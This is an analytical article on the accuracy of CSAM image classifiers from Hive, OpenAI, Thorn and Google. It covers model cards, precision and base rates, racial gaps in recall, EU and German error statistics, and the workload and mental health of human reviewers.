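Hive, a company that sells moderation software, offers a classifier that it developed with Thorn and describes in *CSAM Detection*. The software calculates an embedding of each image, permanently deletes the original file, and works only from the embedding, so Hive does not store any CSAM. It gives each image three scores that sum to 1, one each for pornography that does not involve children, CSAM, and everything else.

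A common way to produce such scores is to calculate a raw total z for each class and then apply this formula:

score of a class = e^z for that class ÷ the sum of e^z over all classes

Suppose the raw totals are 2 for pornography, 1 for CSAM and −2 for everything else. The formula turns them into scores of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. A platform with a CSAM threshold of 0.2 would flag this image, but one with a threshold of 0.5 would not. The lower threshold catches more illegal images but also flags more lawful ones.

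OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to the company's general-purpose classifier, shows the classifier's scores for a frame from a war film. The frame scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the software flags it only for violence. A score of 0.86 would mean that 86% of images with that score are violent only if the developers had adjusted the scores to fit observed frequencies, and even then only for images similar to those they used. The scores can also change when the developers update the model, so OpenAI warns customers that they may need to recalibrate rules based on particular scores.

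A score of zero can mean that the classifier did not check the image. OpenAI's general classifier has a category for sexual content involving minors, but that category covers only text, so an image submitted alone gets a 0. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected CSAM to this classifier and has a separate one for that purpose.

OpenAI also advises developers to treat scores as signals, not automatic decisions to block. According to *Our Approach to Child Safety* by Runway, which makes AI video tools, the company uses hash lists and a CSAM classifier to check everything users provide, and staff review every flag before it reports anything. Runway made 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025.

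### Training on images that are illegal to hold

Developers cannot train and test a CSAM classifier on downloaded images, as they could a classifier for dogs. Possessing CSAM is a crime in most of the world, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, so developers depend on the few bodies that may hold it. OpenAI worked with NCMEC, which let it train and test on access-controlled data from past cases. Other developers use the British police's Child Abuse Image Database, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on it to perform differently. Thorn's product page, *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection*, presents access to sensitive data as a requirement for building an effective tool. Thorn has a commercial reason to stress this, but the claim is plausible.

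A developer without access to illegal images could try combining two classifiers trained on lawful pictures, one for sexual content and one for age. But if each classifier correctly detects what it was trained to find in 90% of illegal images, and their mistakes are independent, the pair will flag only 81% of them.

Another option is to have a general AI model apply a written policy to each item, with no training on examples. OpenAI released a model for this in October 2025. Its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples could still do better. General models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may have narrowed. Even if it has closed, testing how well the model works still requires labelled illegal images.

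Outsiders face the same obstacle. A researcher with access to a CSAM classifier could easily measure how often it flags lawful holiday photographs, but not its recall, because collecting the images needed for that test would be illegal. Until recently the makers had not published the figures either. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) called on them to publish model cards, standard documents that describe how developers built a model, how well it performs and where it is weak. The paper described a "tragedy of first movers", in which the legal constraints and the difficulty of testing discourage any company from publishing first. A company that discloses its misses also invites criticism, and perhaps lawsuits, that competitors avoid by publishing nothing.

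### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

OpenAI broke this pattern on 16 November 2026, when it announced a new image classifier for CSAM, free to organisations that it approves, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. On the same day, OpenAI (2026) published the classifier's model card, which covers the architecture, category definitions, data handling and results of several tests. It is the first model card for any CSAM classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, an organisation that makes free safety software, connected the classifier to its review tool for the launch.

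NCMEC helped design, train and evaluate the classifier. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, this is the first broadly available classifier with a specific signal for whether CSAM may be AI-generated. The signal is separate from the main one, so a platform can flag an image as probable CSAM whether or not it looks synthetic. This design is sensible because a realistic synthetic image may also be illegal, and because a wrong guess about origin won't by itself stop a photograph of a real child from being flagged. The signal could also help companies label their reports, which they have mostly failed to do so far. Like any detector of AI origin, however, it provides only an estimate based on the picture.

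The card has a section on deduplication, which means removing repeated images from the data. Deduplication matters a great deal for CSAM because so many images in circulation are repeats. If copies of one image were in both the training set and the test set, the classifier could score well by recognising it. The test would then measure something close to hash matching and reveal little about how the classifier handles unseen images.

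OpenAI tested the classifier offline and online. In an offline test, developers run it on held-out images with known labels, so they can calculate recall and precision. In an online test, they run it on images that users upload, and reviewers check the ones it flags. This gives its precision but not its recall, because nobody knows how many illegal images it missed. According to the card, precision can differ greatly between the two settings, mainly because illegal images are far rarer among ordinary uploads than in a test set.

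#### Why 48% fewer flags nearly doubles precision

In the online test, OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded images. By its estimate, the new classifier would cut the number of flagged images by 48% and still catch about as many abusive ones. Newsroom America also reports that the images it flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool, which follows from the other two results.

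If the number of abusive images flagged stays the same and the total number of flags falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.92. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive (invented figures):

| | Old tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
| Abusive images among them | 200 | 200 |
| Lawful images among them | 800 | 320 |
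| Precision | 20% | 38% |

In this example, the number of lawful images flagged falls by 60%. It falls by at least 48% whatever the starting point, because all the flags that disappear are for lawful images. This is a large improvement for reviewers and for users with lawful pictures.

The comparison doesn't show how precise either tool was. Precision could have risen from 2% to 4%, or from 45% to 87%. The old tool's precision cannot have been much above 52%, because the new classifier's would then have exceeded 100%.

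Equal counts also don't measure recall, the share of all abusive images that a tool finds. If each tool found 200 abusive images and both missed another 200, each would have a recall of no more than 50%. The tools may also have found different images. If the new classifier and the old tool each found 40 that the other missed, a platform would catch more by running both.

#### What the partners found

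Three companies tried the classifier before its release. Their results, as Newsroom America gives them, measure different things:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as novel CSAM | Precision among the highest scores |
| invideo AI, which makes a video generator | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to enforcement |
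| SafetyKit, which sells automated moderation | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one kind of image |

The results from fal and invideo AI are compatible because they measure different things. fal counted only high-confidence flags, which should be right more often than flags in general. invideo AI counted bans, but a company might not ban someone after a correct flag, or might ban someone whose image turns out not to be CSAM. Reviewers did not confirm 28% of fal's flags as novel CSAM, but some of those images could have been copies of known CSAM rather than lawful images.

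fal's figure is encouraging. It suggests that, at least on a service that hosts generators, a high score is right more often than not. It would still be a poor basis for reporting people automatically, since up to 28 of every 100 flags could be wrong. SafetyKit's 90% means little without the number of lawful drawings that the classifier flagged in the same test.

#### Unequal recall

The card breaks down performance by estimated age, race and sex, and the results are much worse for images tagged as Black. The main signal flagged about 61.3% of the CSAM images in this group, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% in the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged as Black and 10% to 16% of those in the other groups. If the test images resemble what people upload, the classifier is two and a half to four times as likely to miss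 an image of a Black child as an image of a child from another of these groups.

A gap of at least 23 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, because even with only about 100 images tagged as Black, the usual margin of error would be roughly 10 points either way.

The cause is still unknown. The training data may have included too few such images, or their labels may have been less reliable. Lowering the threshold for all images would catch some of the missed ones but also flag more lawful pictures of everyone. Better training data would be a better remedy, but OpenAI depends on others to supply it. Rodriguez and colleagues also criticise the categories, because US racial labels do not measure physical appearance, which is what a classifier responds to.

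They nevertheless praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, and they are right to, because a company should not look worse than its competitors merely because it measured the problem. Earlier research found similar disparities in other image filters, so competing CSAM classifiers may well have the same problem, but outsiders can't tell because the makers do not publish comparable figures.

According to ROOST, the card also acknowledges that the classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. Estimating age is probably not the difficulty with the youngest children, since people can easily see that a very young child is a child. The lack of video testing is a serious gap given the recent surge in AI-generated videos.

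Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the project. OpenAI ran the main tests, NCMEC helped with both development and evaluation, and the partners were early users. Camille François, who co-wrote both articles on model cards, works for ROOST. The unflattering results are therefore the most credible. The card itself calls for shared, independent tests of CSAM classifiers, and ROOST has begun a research project on their accuracy, led by Rebecca Portnoff. A body that may lawfully hold the images could run each company's classifier on the same test set and publish the scores, so the images would never have to leave its computers.

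### Thorn's and Google's classifiers

Thorn and Google offered classifiers for novel CSAM well before OpenAI did. OpenAI was using Thorn's classifier on uploads in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*. That classifier may therefore be the "existing tool" in the 48% comparison, though Newsroom America does not name the tool.

Thorn sells its classifier for images and video as part of a product called Safer. Thorn also markets it to AI companies for checking a generator's training data, the files users give it and the pictures it produces. The product description, *Expert-backed solutions for CSE text and CSAM detection*, says that the software estimates how likely a file is to contain CSAM and that customers choose a precision level. A precision level is easier to understand than a raw threshold, but a threshold that gives 95% precision on Thorn's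 test images may give much less on a customer's uploads, where the mix of pictures is different.

Google's Content Safety API also covers images and video. It assigns each file a priority for human review, and a higher priority means the file is more likely to contain CSAM, according to OpenAI's developer guide. A ranking only has to put the files in the right order, so nobody has to interpret a score of 0.86. In practice, the number of reviewers then determines the threshold. If a team can check 500 files a day, it sees the 500 with the highest priority. On a day with twice as many uploads, it still checks 500, so it may not review a file that it would have seen the day before.

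| | OpenAI | Thorn | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files covered | Images | Images and video | Images and video |
| What the customer gets | A signal for CSAM and another for AI generation | An estimated likelihood, with a choice of precision level | A priority for review |
| Public model card | Yes | No | No |

The last row means we can't say which of the three is the most accurate. Rodriguez and colleagues write that platforms have relied on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers" for this work. Thorn and Google may have excellent internal results, but a small company choosing between them has to trust the seller or run its own trial. A trial on its own uploads will not show what the tool misses.

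### What an image cannot show

Better data and more testing would remove some of a classifier's errors. Others would remain because the picture does not contain the answer.

A classifier that uses only pixels has to give two identical pictures the same score. Suppose 100 pictures look alike in every relevant way, but 30 are illegal because of facts outside the picture. A platform that flags all 100 wrongly flags 70 lawful pictures, while flagging none misses the 30 illegal ones. More training can't solve this, though a person who knows those outside facts might sort the pictures correctly.

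Age is the most common difficulty of this kind. The legal cutoff is an exact birthday, but a person looks much the same the day before turning 18 and the day after. Images in Hive's "pornography" and "CSAM" classes can differ only in the age of the person shown. For a young adult who looks 17, a good classifier would split its score between the two, perhaps 0.5 and 0.49. That split would reflect the real uncertainty, but the platform still has to choose. Police records of identified victims sometimes establish the age of a person in a photograph, but they cannot do so for a generated image of a person who does not exist. The legal judgment then depends on how old the figure appears to be, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

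Intimate pictures of adults also don't show whether the people in them consented. A picture that a couple took for themselves is lawful, but the same file can become illegal when one of them posts it without the other's permission.

With children, consent is irrelevant, but a picture's purpose can still matter. Parents photograph their babies in the bath, and a parent may photograph a child's rash or injury because a doctor has asked for a picture. Classifiers look for visual patterns, and some of those patterns can also appear in lawful family and medical pictures. The message to the doctor would explain the medical picture, but an image classifier does not receive it. A news photograph of a naked child running from a bombing may be an important record of a war, but the classifier does not receive the article around it either.

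An image also cannot show who posted it. The main example in *One Law, Two Problems* (Wilde, 2026), a critique of proposed EU scanning rules, comes from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. In 2024, specialist prosecutors there turned away about 2,300 referrals without investigating because they judged the suspects innocent. Someone had hijacked the suspects' social media accounts and used them to post abuse material. The software may have been right about every image, but suspicion still fell on the wrong people. Hash matching has the same weakness, since a match also identifies only the picture and the account.

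A platform can reduce some of these errors by giving reviewers context, such as the caption, the conversation and signs that someone has taken over the account. But the software then has to examine much more of a user's private communication than one picture.

### When a new generator changes the pictures

A classifier works best on images that resemble its training data. Photographs from different cameras share many traits, such as grain, the way lenses blur a background and the way people tend to frame a shot. During training, a network may rely on these traits because they help it sort the training images, without its developers noticing. A generator can produce the same kind of content with different textures, lighting or composition. The features then change, so an illegal image may score below the threshold.

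*UnsafeBench* (2024) tested unsafe-image classifiers on real and AI-generated pictures in 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for its DALL·E image generator. Classifiers trained only on real pictures tended to do worse on generated ones. The benchmark is two years old and does not measure CSAM classifiers specifically, but the cause it identifies would apply to them too.

OpenAI's card reports performance on AI-generated material as well as photographs, which is a clear advance. But a test set built from past cases can contain only the output of generators that already existed, so a good result on it does not guarantee a good result on images from a generator released later.

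An overall recall figure can easily hide such a problem. If s is the share of illegal images that come from the new generator, then:

overall recall = (1 − s) × recall on older kinds of image + s × recall on the new kind

Suppose a classifier's recall is 90% on older kinds of illegal images and 60% on those from a new generator (invented figures). If the new generator's images make up 1% of illegal images, roughly the share of all synthetic images in the IWF's 2025 total, overall recall is 89.7%. That is only 0.3 percentage points below 90%, even though the classifier misses 40% of the new generator's illegal images. If their share rises to half, overall recall drops to 75%. Developers therefore need to measure recall separately for each major generator.

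An unfamiliar drawing style or an unusually smooth face might also push a lawful picture of an adult above the classifier's threshold. Reviewers would at least notice these errors, because they check the flagged pictures. They do not see the images the classifier misses, so a platform might see the number of flags fall and conclude that there was less abuse.

The usual remedy is to keep adding recent examples to the training data. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* describes how the company continuously collects data based on real use, labels it and retrains its general classifier. For CSAM, this process depends on the few organisations that may hold the images. Their analysts must first find and confirm enough images from the new generator, and developers must then retrain and retest the classifier under controlled access.

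The labels used to train a network to detect AI-generated images can also be wrong, because analysts cannot always tell a synthetic image from a photograph. If they label a synthetic image as a photograph, training on that label will push the network towards the same mistake. Labels are therefore likely to be least reliable for images from the most realistic generators.

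## Rare targets and the cost of false positives

Illegal images are so rare that, on a large service, even a classifier that is right about 99.9% of lawful images can flag more than a hundred lawful images for every illegal one.

### Precision from three rates

Let p be the prevalence of illegal images (in the earlier hash formula, p meant the chance of an accidental match). Let r be the classifier's recall and f its false-positive rate. Out of N images, Np are illegal, and the classifier flags Npr of them. The other N(1 − p) are lawful, and it flags N(1 − p)f of those. In the formula for precision, N cancels out:

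precision = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a platform has 100 million images a day left after removing hash matches, and 1,000 of them are illegal. Prevalence is then one in 100,000. Suppose also that its classifier has a recall of 0.9. These figures are invented, and later sections reuse them.

| | f = 0.1% | f = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal images flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Illegal images missed | 100 | 100 |
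| Lawful images flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 47% |

Better recall would barely change the first column, because even a classifier that caught all 1,000 illegal images would have a precision of 1%. Reducing f helps much more, but the reduction has to be very large. Cutting the number of flags by 48% without losing any illegal images, roughly what OpenAI estimated for its new classifier, would raise precision from 0.9% to 1.7%. To reach 99% precision, the classifier could flag no more than nine lawful images a day out of almost 100 million.

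Running hash matching first lowers the classifier's precision, because matching removes illegal images and hardly any lawful ones. If the day's uploads had also included 9,000 copies of listed images, and the platform had run the classifier before matching, precision at an f of 0.1% would have been about 8%. The increase would have come from images that a hash list could have caught, not from any improvement in judging novel images.

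Prevalence also varies greatly between services. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) reviews a temporary EU law that let messaging services scan for CSAM, and gives some companies' figures for 2023 and 2024. The table below shows how the same imaginary classifier would perform on three services, using two of those figures and the IWF's figure for its matching service for smaller firms.

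| Service | Share of scanned items identified as CSAM | Precision if r = 0.9 and f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| IWF's service for smaller firms, 2025 | 1 in 770 | 54% |
| Microsoft, worldwide, 2024 | 1 in 370,000 | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn, EU, 2024 | 1 in 24 million | 0.004% |

These shares cover only what the companies found, and much of that was known material, so they are a rough guide to how common new images are. Still, a classifier whose flags are correct about half the time on one service could be almost always wrong when it flags an image on another.

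The European Commission conflates precision with the false-positive rate. It reports that Thorn's classifier can be set to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Both figures can be true only if at least 9% of the scanned images are illegal, which is plausible for a test set but not for a large platform's uploads. In the worked example, the same false-positive rate gives a precision of 0.9%. Thorn's figure also covers known and new CSAM together.

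Security researchers ran into this problem long before image classifiers were common. *Base-Rate Fallacy* (Axelsson, 2000) analysed software that monitors computer systems for intruders. Some of these programs looked for the signatures of known attacks, much as hash lists are used to find known images, and so were weak against new attacks. Researchers had therefore proposed combining them with programs that looked for unusual behaviour, a role close to that of classifiers.

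*Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides (Beznosov, 2012), reproduces Axelsson's central calculation. Axelsson imagined a system that produced a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. With a false-positive rate of 0.001%, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%. If it caught 70% of them, precision would still be 58%. But with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision would be about 2% even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that such systems were limited by their ability to suppress false alarms, and expected security staff to start ignoring a system that was usually wrong.

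### When a flag justifies action

A flag with a 0.9% chance of being right can still be useful. It depends on what the platform does with it.

Let q be the probability that a flagged image is illegal. C_wrong is the cost of acting against a lawful image, and C_miss is the cost of not acting against an illegal one. If the platform acts, the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_wrong. If it doesn't, the expected cost is q × C_miss. Acting is therefore the better choice when

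q > C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_miss)

The threshold for acting depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful action. If a miss is nine times as bad, the platform should act whenever q is above 10%. The ratios below are invented, but they show why one threshold can't serve every purpose.

| Action | What a mistake does to a user with a lawful image | C_wrong : C_miss | Act if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
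| Queue for review | A stranger sees a private picture | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |
| Block the image | The user can't share that picture | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| Ban the account | The user may lose contacts, messages and photographs | 4 : 1 | 80% |
| Report to police without review | Police may investigate an innocent person | 19 : 1 | 95% |

C_miss is relatively small for a police report, despite the seriousness of the crime, because it counts only the extra harm from not taking that step. If the platform sends the image to a reviewer instead of reporting it immediately, the main loss is time. That delay can still matter a great deal. In 2025, NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports to police, about one in 400 of all those it received, because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. If there is no reviewer, not reporting could mean that nobody ever looks for the child, and the threshold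 should be much lower.

In the worked example, a typical flag at an f of 0.1% justifies human review but no stronger action. At 0.001%, the platform could also block the image until it is reviewed, but it should not ban anyone. These conclusions apply to the average flag. The highest-scoring images may justify stronger action, but the platform would first have to check how often images with such scores turn out to be illegal on its own service.

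Any probability threshold a platform sets for blocking images implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful block. If it blocks images at a probability of 10%, it is treating a miss as nine times as bad, whether or not anyone has written that down. One objection is that nobody can put a number on the harm of child abuse, and the European Commission makes a similar point when it declines to judge the scanning law by a number of children rescued. But stating the ratio at least lets other people argue with a judgement the platform has already made.

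A more serious problem is that the company chooses the threshold, but most of the harm falls on the child when it misses something and on the user when it makes a wrongful report. A US company can be fined for failing to report CSAM it knows about, while an unnecessary report costs it very little. A company that considers only its own costs will therefore report too much, as Amazon did when it sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of unchecked matches.

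Police can also skip a simple check. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), Germany's federal criminal police, told the hosting company Flokinet to remove two videos that it described as criminal. One showed the composer Hans Zimmer at work, and the other was a song by a Spanish opera singer. Flokinet didn't host either video, since the links led to an alternative viewer for YouTube that had been offline for six months. The BKA had automatically collected the links from criminal platforms and passed them on, without using a classifier. Anyone who had opened them would have noticed the mistake. Flokinet objected within two hours, but the BKA withdrew the request only later that week, after a journalist had asked about it.

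### The error rates companies reported

The EU law required companies to report how often their tools were wrong. Five did so for 2023 and 2024, but they calculated their figures in different ways. The European Commission published the figures.

| Company | Error figure, 2023 | Error figure, 2024 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that reviewers did not confirm as CSAM |
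| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Decisions reversed, as a share of all items acted on |
| Yubo, a social app | 20% | 13% | Automatic flags on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account restrictions reversed, as a share of appeals |
| Microsoft | None | None | Microsoft said it had too little data |

Google and Yubo give the share of flags that were wrong, which is 1 minus precision. Google's matching therefore had a precision of about 99% in both years, which fits the expectation that a good hash list rarely leads to mistakes. None of these figures is the false-positive rate f. Calculating f for Google would also require the number of lawful items it scanned, which it did not provide.

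Meta's figure includes only the mistakes that users challenged and Meta then acknowledged. Users appealed about 7% of its decisions in 2023 and 5% in 2024, and fewer than one in twenty of those appeals succeeded. Some people with lawful images may not have appealed, so the true error rate could be higher. LinkedIn had no appeals to count, so its 0% is not evidence of accuracy.

Only Yubo's figures concern new material, and they may be of little use for judging image detection. The European Commission describes them in one place as covering both new CSAM and grooming, meaning attempts to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. Elsewhere it gives Yubo's accuracy as 87%, the complement of the 13%, but for text-based grooming detection alone. Even if the figure covers both, grooming made up 3,742 of the 4,484 cases Yubo identified in 2024. Google also used classifiers for new CSAM, but its error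 figures cover only hash matching. The review therefore contains no usable error rate for a classifier that judges unseen images.

The European Commission cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, which matches images against known ones, has a false-positive rate of no more than 1 in 50 billion, but does not say whether the rate is per image or per comparison between two hashes. If it is per image, the platform in the worked example would wrongly flag one picture about every 500 days. If it is per comparison, and the platform checks each image against 10 million hashes, it could wrongly flag up to 20,000 a day.

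The European Commission concluded that "the available data are insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the benefits to children justified the intrusion on users. It added that there were no signs that the law was disproportionate, citing the thousands of children whom authorities had identified and the millions of images and videos that companies had removed. However, Germany reported 19,344 of the 22,473 identified children in the 2024 total, and its count includes cases that may not have involved the internet. Governments also could not clearly link convictions to companies' reports.

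Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a prominent critic of message scanning, calls this an argument from ignorance. In *Chat control evaluation report*, he argues that lawmakers have to show that such a measure is necessary and can't rely on missing data to do so. This is a fair criticism of the Commission's conclusion, but Breyer misreads the error figures. The Commission notes that they do not take human review into account, and Breyer infers that the tools are even less accurate than they appear. The note means that the figures describe the tools before review has removed any mistakes.

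### The German police figures

Breyer writes that the true error rate is 50–75%, citing the German police and a former EU commissioner. Figures like this usually come from the BKA's statistics on the reports it receives from NCMEC. According to the German interior ministry's press release *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025), the BKA received 205,728 of these reports in 2024, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375 (48%) were not.

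The year before was similar. The BKA's infographic *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte zum Nachteil von Kindern und Jugendlichen* gives a total of 180,287 reports for 2023. Members of parliament put the relevant ones at 89,336 in a question to the government, printed with the reply in the Bundesregierung's *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025). According to Meister's *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026), the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day in June 2026, about half of them not relevant. The article quotes Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left party member of parliament, who called almost half of them false reports and said these intruded on the intimate privacy of minors in particular.

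NCMEC's reports come from hash matching, classifiers, moderators and users' complaints, and the German figures don't separate them, so the 48% is not the error rate of a classifier. Some reports concern grooming or trafficking and may not involve an illegal image. A report can also contain too little information to establish a crime.

The BKA also applies German law, while the companies report what appears to be illegal under US law, so a tool can find what a company wants and still produce a report that German police can't use. Swedish authorities told the European Commission that some of the NCMEC reports they receive don't describe crimes under Swedish law either. The German ministry doesn't give reasons for the 99,375, so it is unclear how many were due to differences in law and how many to mistakes about an image.

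The legal outcome can also depend on more than the image. According to the Bundesregierung, German prosecutors have again been able to drop minor cases since 2024, for example when a parent finds an illegal picture on a child's phone and forwards it to a teacher as a warning. A classifier that flagged the picture would have been correct, even though the parent deserved no punishment.

Suppose, though, that every report had come from a classifier and every irrelevant one was its mistake. The 48% would still be a share of reports, not of lawful images. With the prevalence and recall of the worked example, the classifier's f would be about 0.0008%, meaning that it would wrongly flag about one lawful image in 119,000. It would be right about 99.999% of lawful images even though almost half of its reports were wrong.

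Staff at Germany's BKA had to sort through about 270 irrelevant reports a day in 2024, each of which could contain somebody's private pictures or messages. BKA president Holger Münch said the year's reports led the agency to pass cases to state authorities about 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. The relevant reports beyond that number aren't necessarily mistakes, since several reports can concern the same user.

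Child-protection organisations focus more on what happens between a flag and a report. Sexton compares detection to slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer has holes but the next one covers them. Layering works well for catching illegal images, but each additional detector adds false positives, which only a layer that checks the flags, such as human review, removes.

All five companies told the European Commission that people audit their hash matches. In 2023 Google's staff were still reviewing all possible new CSAM before reporting it. If every company did this, most of a classifier's mistakes would never reach the police, but a stranger would still have looked at the wrongly flagged pictures.

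Even then, review can't fully make up for a poor classifier. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the illegal images they see and wrongly confirm 1% of the lawful ones. With an f of 0.001%, the platform in the worked example would report 855 illegal images and 10 lawful ones a day, a precision of 99%. With an f of 0.1%, it would report 855 illegal images and 1,000 lawful ones, so more than half of its reports would be wrong. A second reviewer could reduce the 1,000 to about 10, but only if the two reviewers made their mistakes independently. In practice they would probably struggle with many of the same pictures, such as those of young adults who look 17.

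## What reviewers, hotlines and police have to absorb

Hash matching needs little human labour because platforms reuse decisions that people have already made. NCMEC's checks on a listed image, for example, serve for every copy that users upload later. With a classifier, someone has to look at every flag, so the work depends on precision:

reviews per illegal image found = 1 ÷ precision

In the worked example, a false-positive rate (f) of 0.1% gave a precision of 0.9%, or about 112 reviews for each illegal image found. That image can go on a hash list, so the decision about it can be reused if the image reappears. Most of the other 111 decisions are useful only once. A platform could keep hashes of lawful pictures its reviewers have cleared, but a private family photograph may never come up again.

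The hotlines' workload also depends on how many files are repeats. NCMEC labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025 with details such as the type of content and the children's estimated ages. Most of the images and videos that companies sent it that year were repeats. If all of them had been new, it would have had 2.6 times as many to assess.

### 833 hours a day

At an f of 0.1%, the platform in the worked example gets about 100,000 flags a day. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds takes about 833 hours. If each reviewer does six hours of reviewing a day, the platform needs about 140 reviewers on duty every day, or about 195 employees working five days a week.

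| | f = 0.1% | f = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | about 100,000 | about 1,900 |
| Hours of review | 833 | 16 |
| Reviewers on duty | 140 | 3 |
| Illegal images each reviewer sees in a day | about 6 | 300 |

The better classifier cuts review hours by 98%, but people still have to look at the same 900 illegal images. If the platform cuts the team in proportion, each remaining reviewer sees almost 50 times as much abuse. The platform would do better to keep more reviewers and give them other work for most of the day.

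Six hours is also a lot for this kind of material. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed moderators in several countries. Those in the United States spent an average of 4.7 hours a day on potentially distressing content, and an international group spent 3.0. If each reviewer worked on this material for three hours, the platform would need about 280 reviewers on duty.

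### Shortening the queue

Reviewers can save time by ranking flags by score and reviewing only the highest. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring flags contain 700 of the 900 illegal images. Reviewing only those 10,000 flags would take 83 hours instead of 833, but nobody would see the other 200 illegal images.

Those 200 would not be a random selection. OpenAI's classifier misses more images tagged as Black and performs worse on the youngest children, so it probably also tends to give illegal images of these children lower scores when it does flag them. The score also estimates only whether an image is illegal, not whether a child is in danger now.

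Software can also group pictures with nearly identical perceptual hashes, so that a reviewer judges one and applies the decision to the rest. This works well for viral pictures and for slight variations on one generated image. But an innocent photograph and an abusive alteration of it can end up in the same group.

Companies can group their reports too. In a letter to Chuck Grassley, chair of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Meta (2026) describes combining reports of viral content and memes, and says this contributed significantly to the fall in CyberTipline reports in 2024. Grouping spares police a lot of repetition. But people may share the same image for different reasons, and one of them could be the abuser, so a combined report needs to keep each user's details.

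Small companies may have no review system. ROOST offers them Coop, free software that they run on their own servers. Coop provides review queues, automatic enforcement rules, appeals and built-in reporting to NCMEC. It accepts flags from hash matching, Google's Content Safety API and OpenAI's new classifier.

OpenAI approves an organisation for its free classifier only if it has a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. According to ROOST, other free tools for novel CSAM have the same condition, and Coop is the only free tool for doing both. The condition makes sense when fewer than one flag in a hundred may be correct, but an organisation that has a way to review flags may still not review them all.

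A small service can manage the hours. A forum that receives 100,000 images a day would get about 100 flags a day at an f of 0.1%, or 50 minutes of work. But Coop doesn't supply a reviewer, and a forum with one volunteer moderator is unlikely to have a counsellor.

### What the work does to people

Gauthier and colleagues recruited their international group of 166 moderators through contractors, targeting India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About two-thirds had reviewed material showing physical or sexual abuse of children. On standard questionnaires, 26% scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% above that for depression.

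The same team also interviewed 19 US moderators and, for comparison, 26 people who labelled data or did technical support. Five of the 19 moderators had scored above the questionnaire's cutoff for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. In the interviews, the moderators' symptoms were clearly worse than the other group's but averaged only about 5 on a scale from 0 to 80.

Depression may be the greater concern. The moderators were about eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder, though the sample was so small that the true ratio could be much lower or higher.

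The evidence is mixed on whether seeing more of this material does more harm. In 2025, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reported more psychological distress and secondary trauma, meaning symptoms caused by other people's trauma, among moderators who saw distressing content daily. But the survey counted content that the moderators themselves found distressing, and people who are already struggling may find more of it distressing. In Gauthier and colleagues' international group, hours of exposure did not predict PTSD or depression symptoms once the analysis included other features of the job.

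Police surveys have found similar results. *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 500 US investigators, forensic examiners and others in criminal justice. The amount of material they viewed had almost no relationship with their symptoms, although those who often saw violent material had slightly more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. These findings don't show that exposure is safe, because surveys of current staff miss people who have quit, who may be the ones the work harmed most.

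#### What seems to help

In the police survey, people tended to have fewer symptoms if they had more control over their work, heard more often how cases ended, or worked for an agency with a wellness programme. These relationships were weak, with the strongest correlations at about 0.2, which accounts for roughly 4% of the differences in people's symptoms. A single survey also can't establish which came first. Only 21 of the 500 worked under rotations or time limits, too few to show whether either helps.

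Platform reviewers may never learn whether a report led to a child being found. Companies could try telling them how cases end, which would take few resources but would require police and NCMEC to send companies more information.

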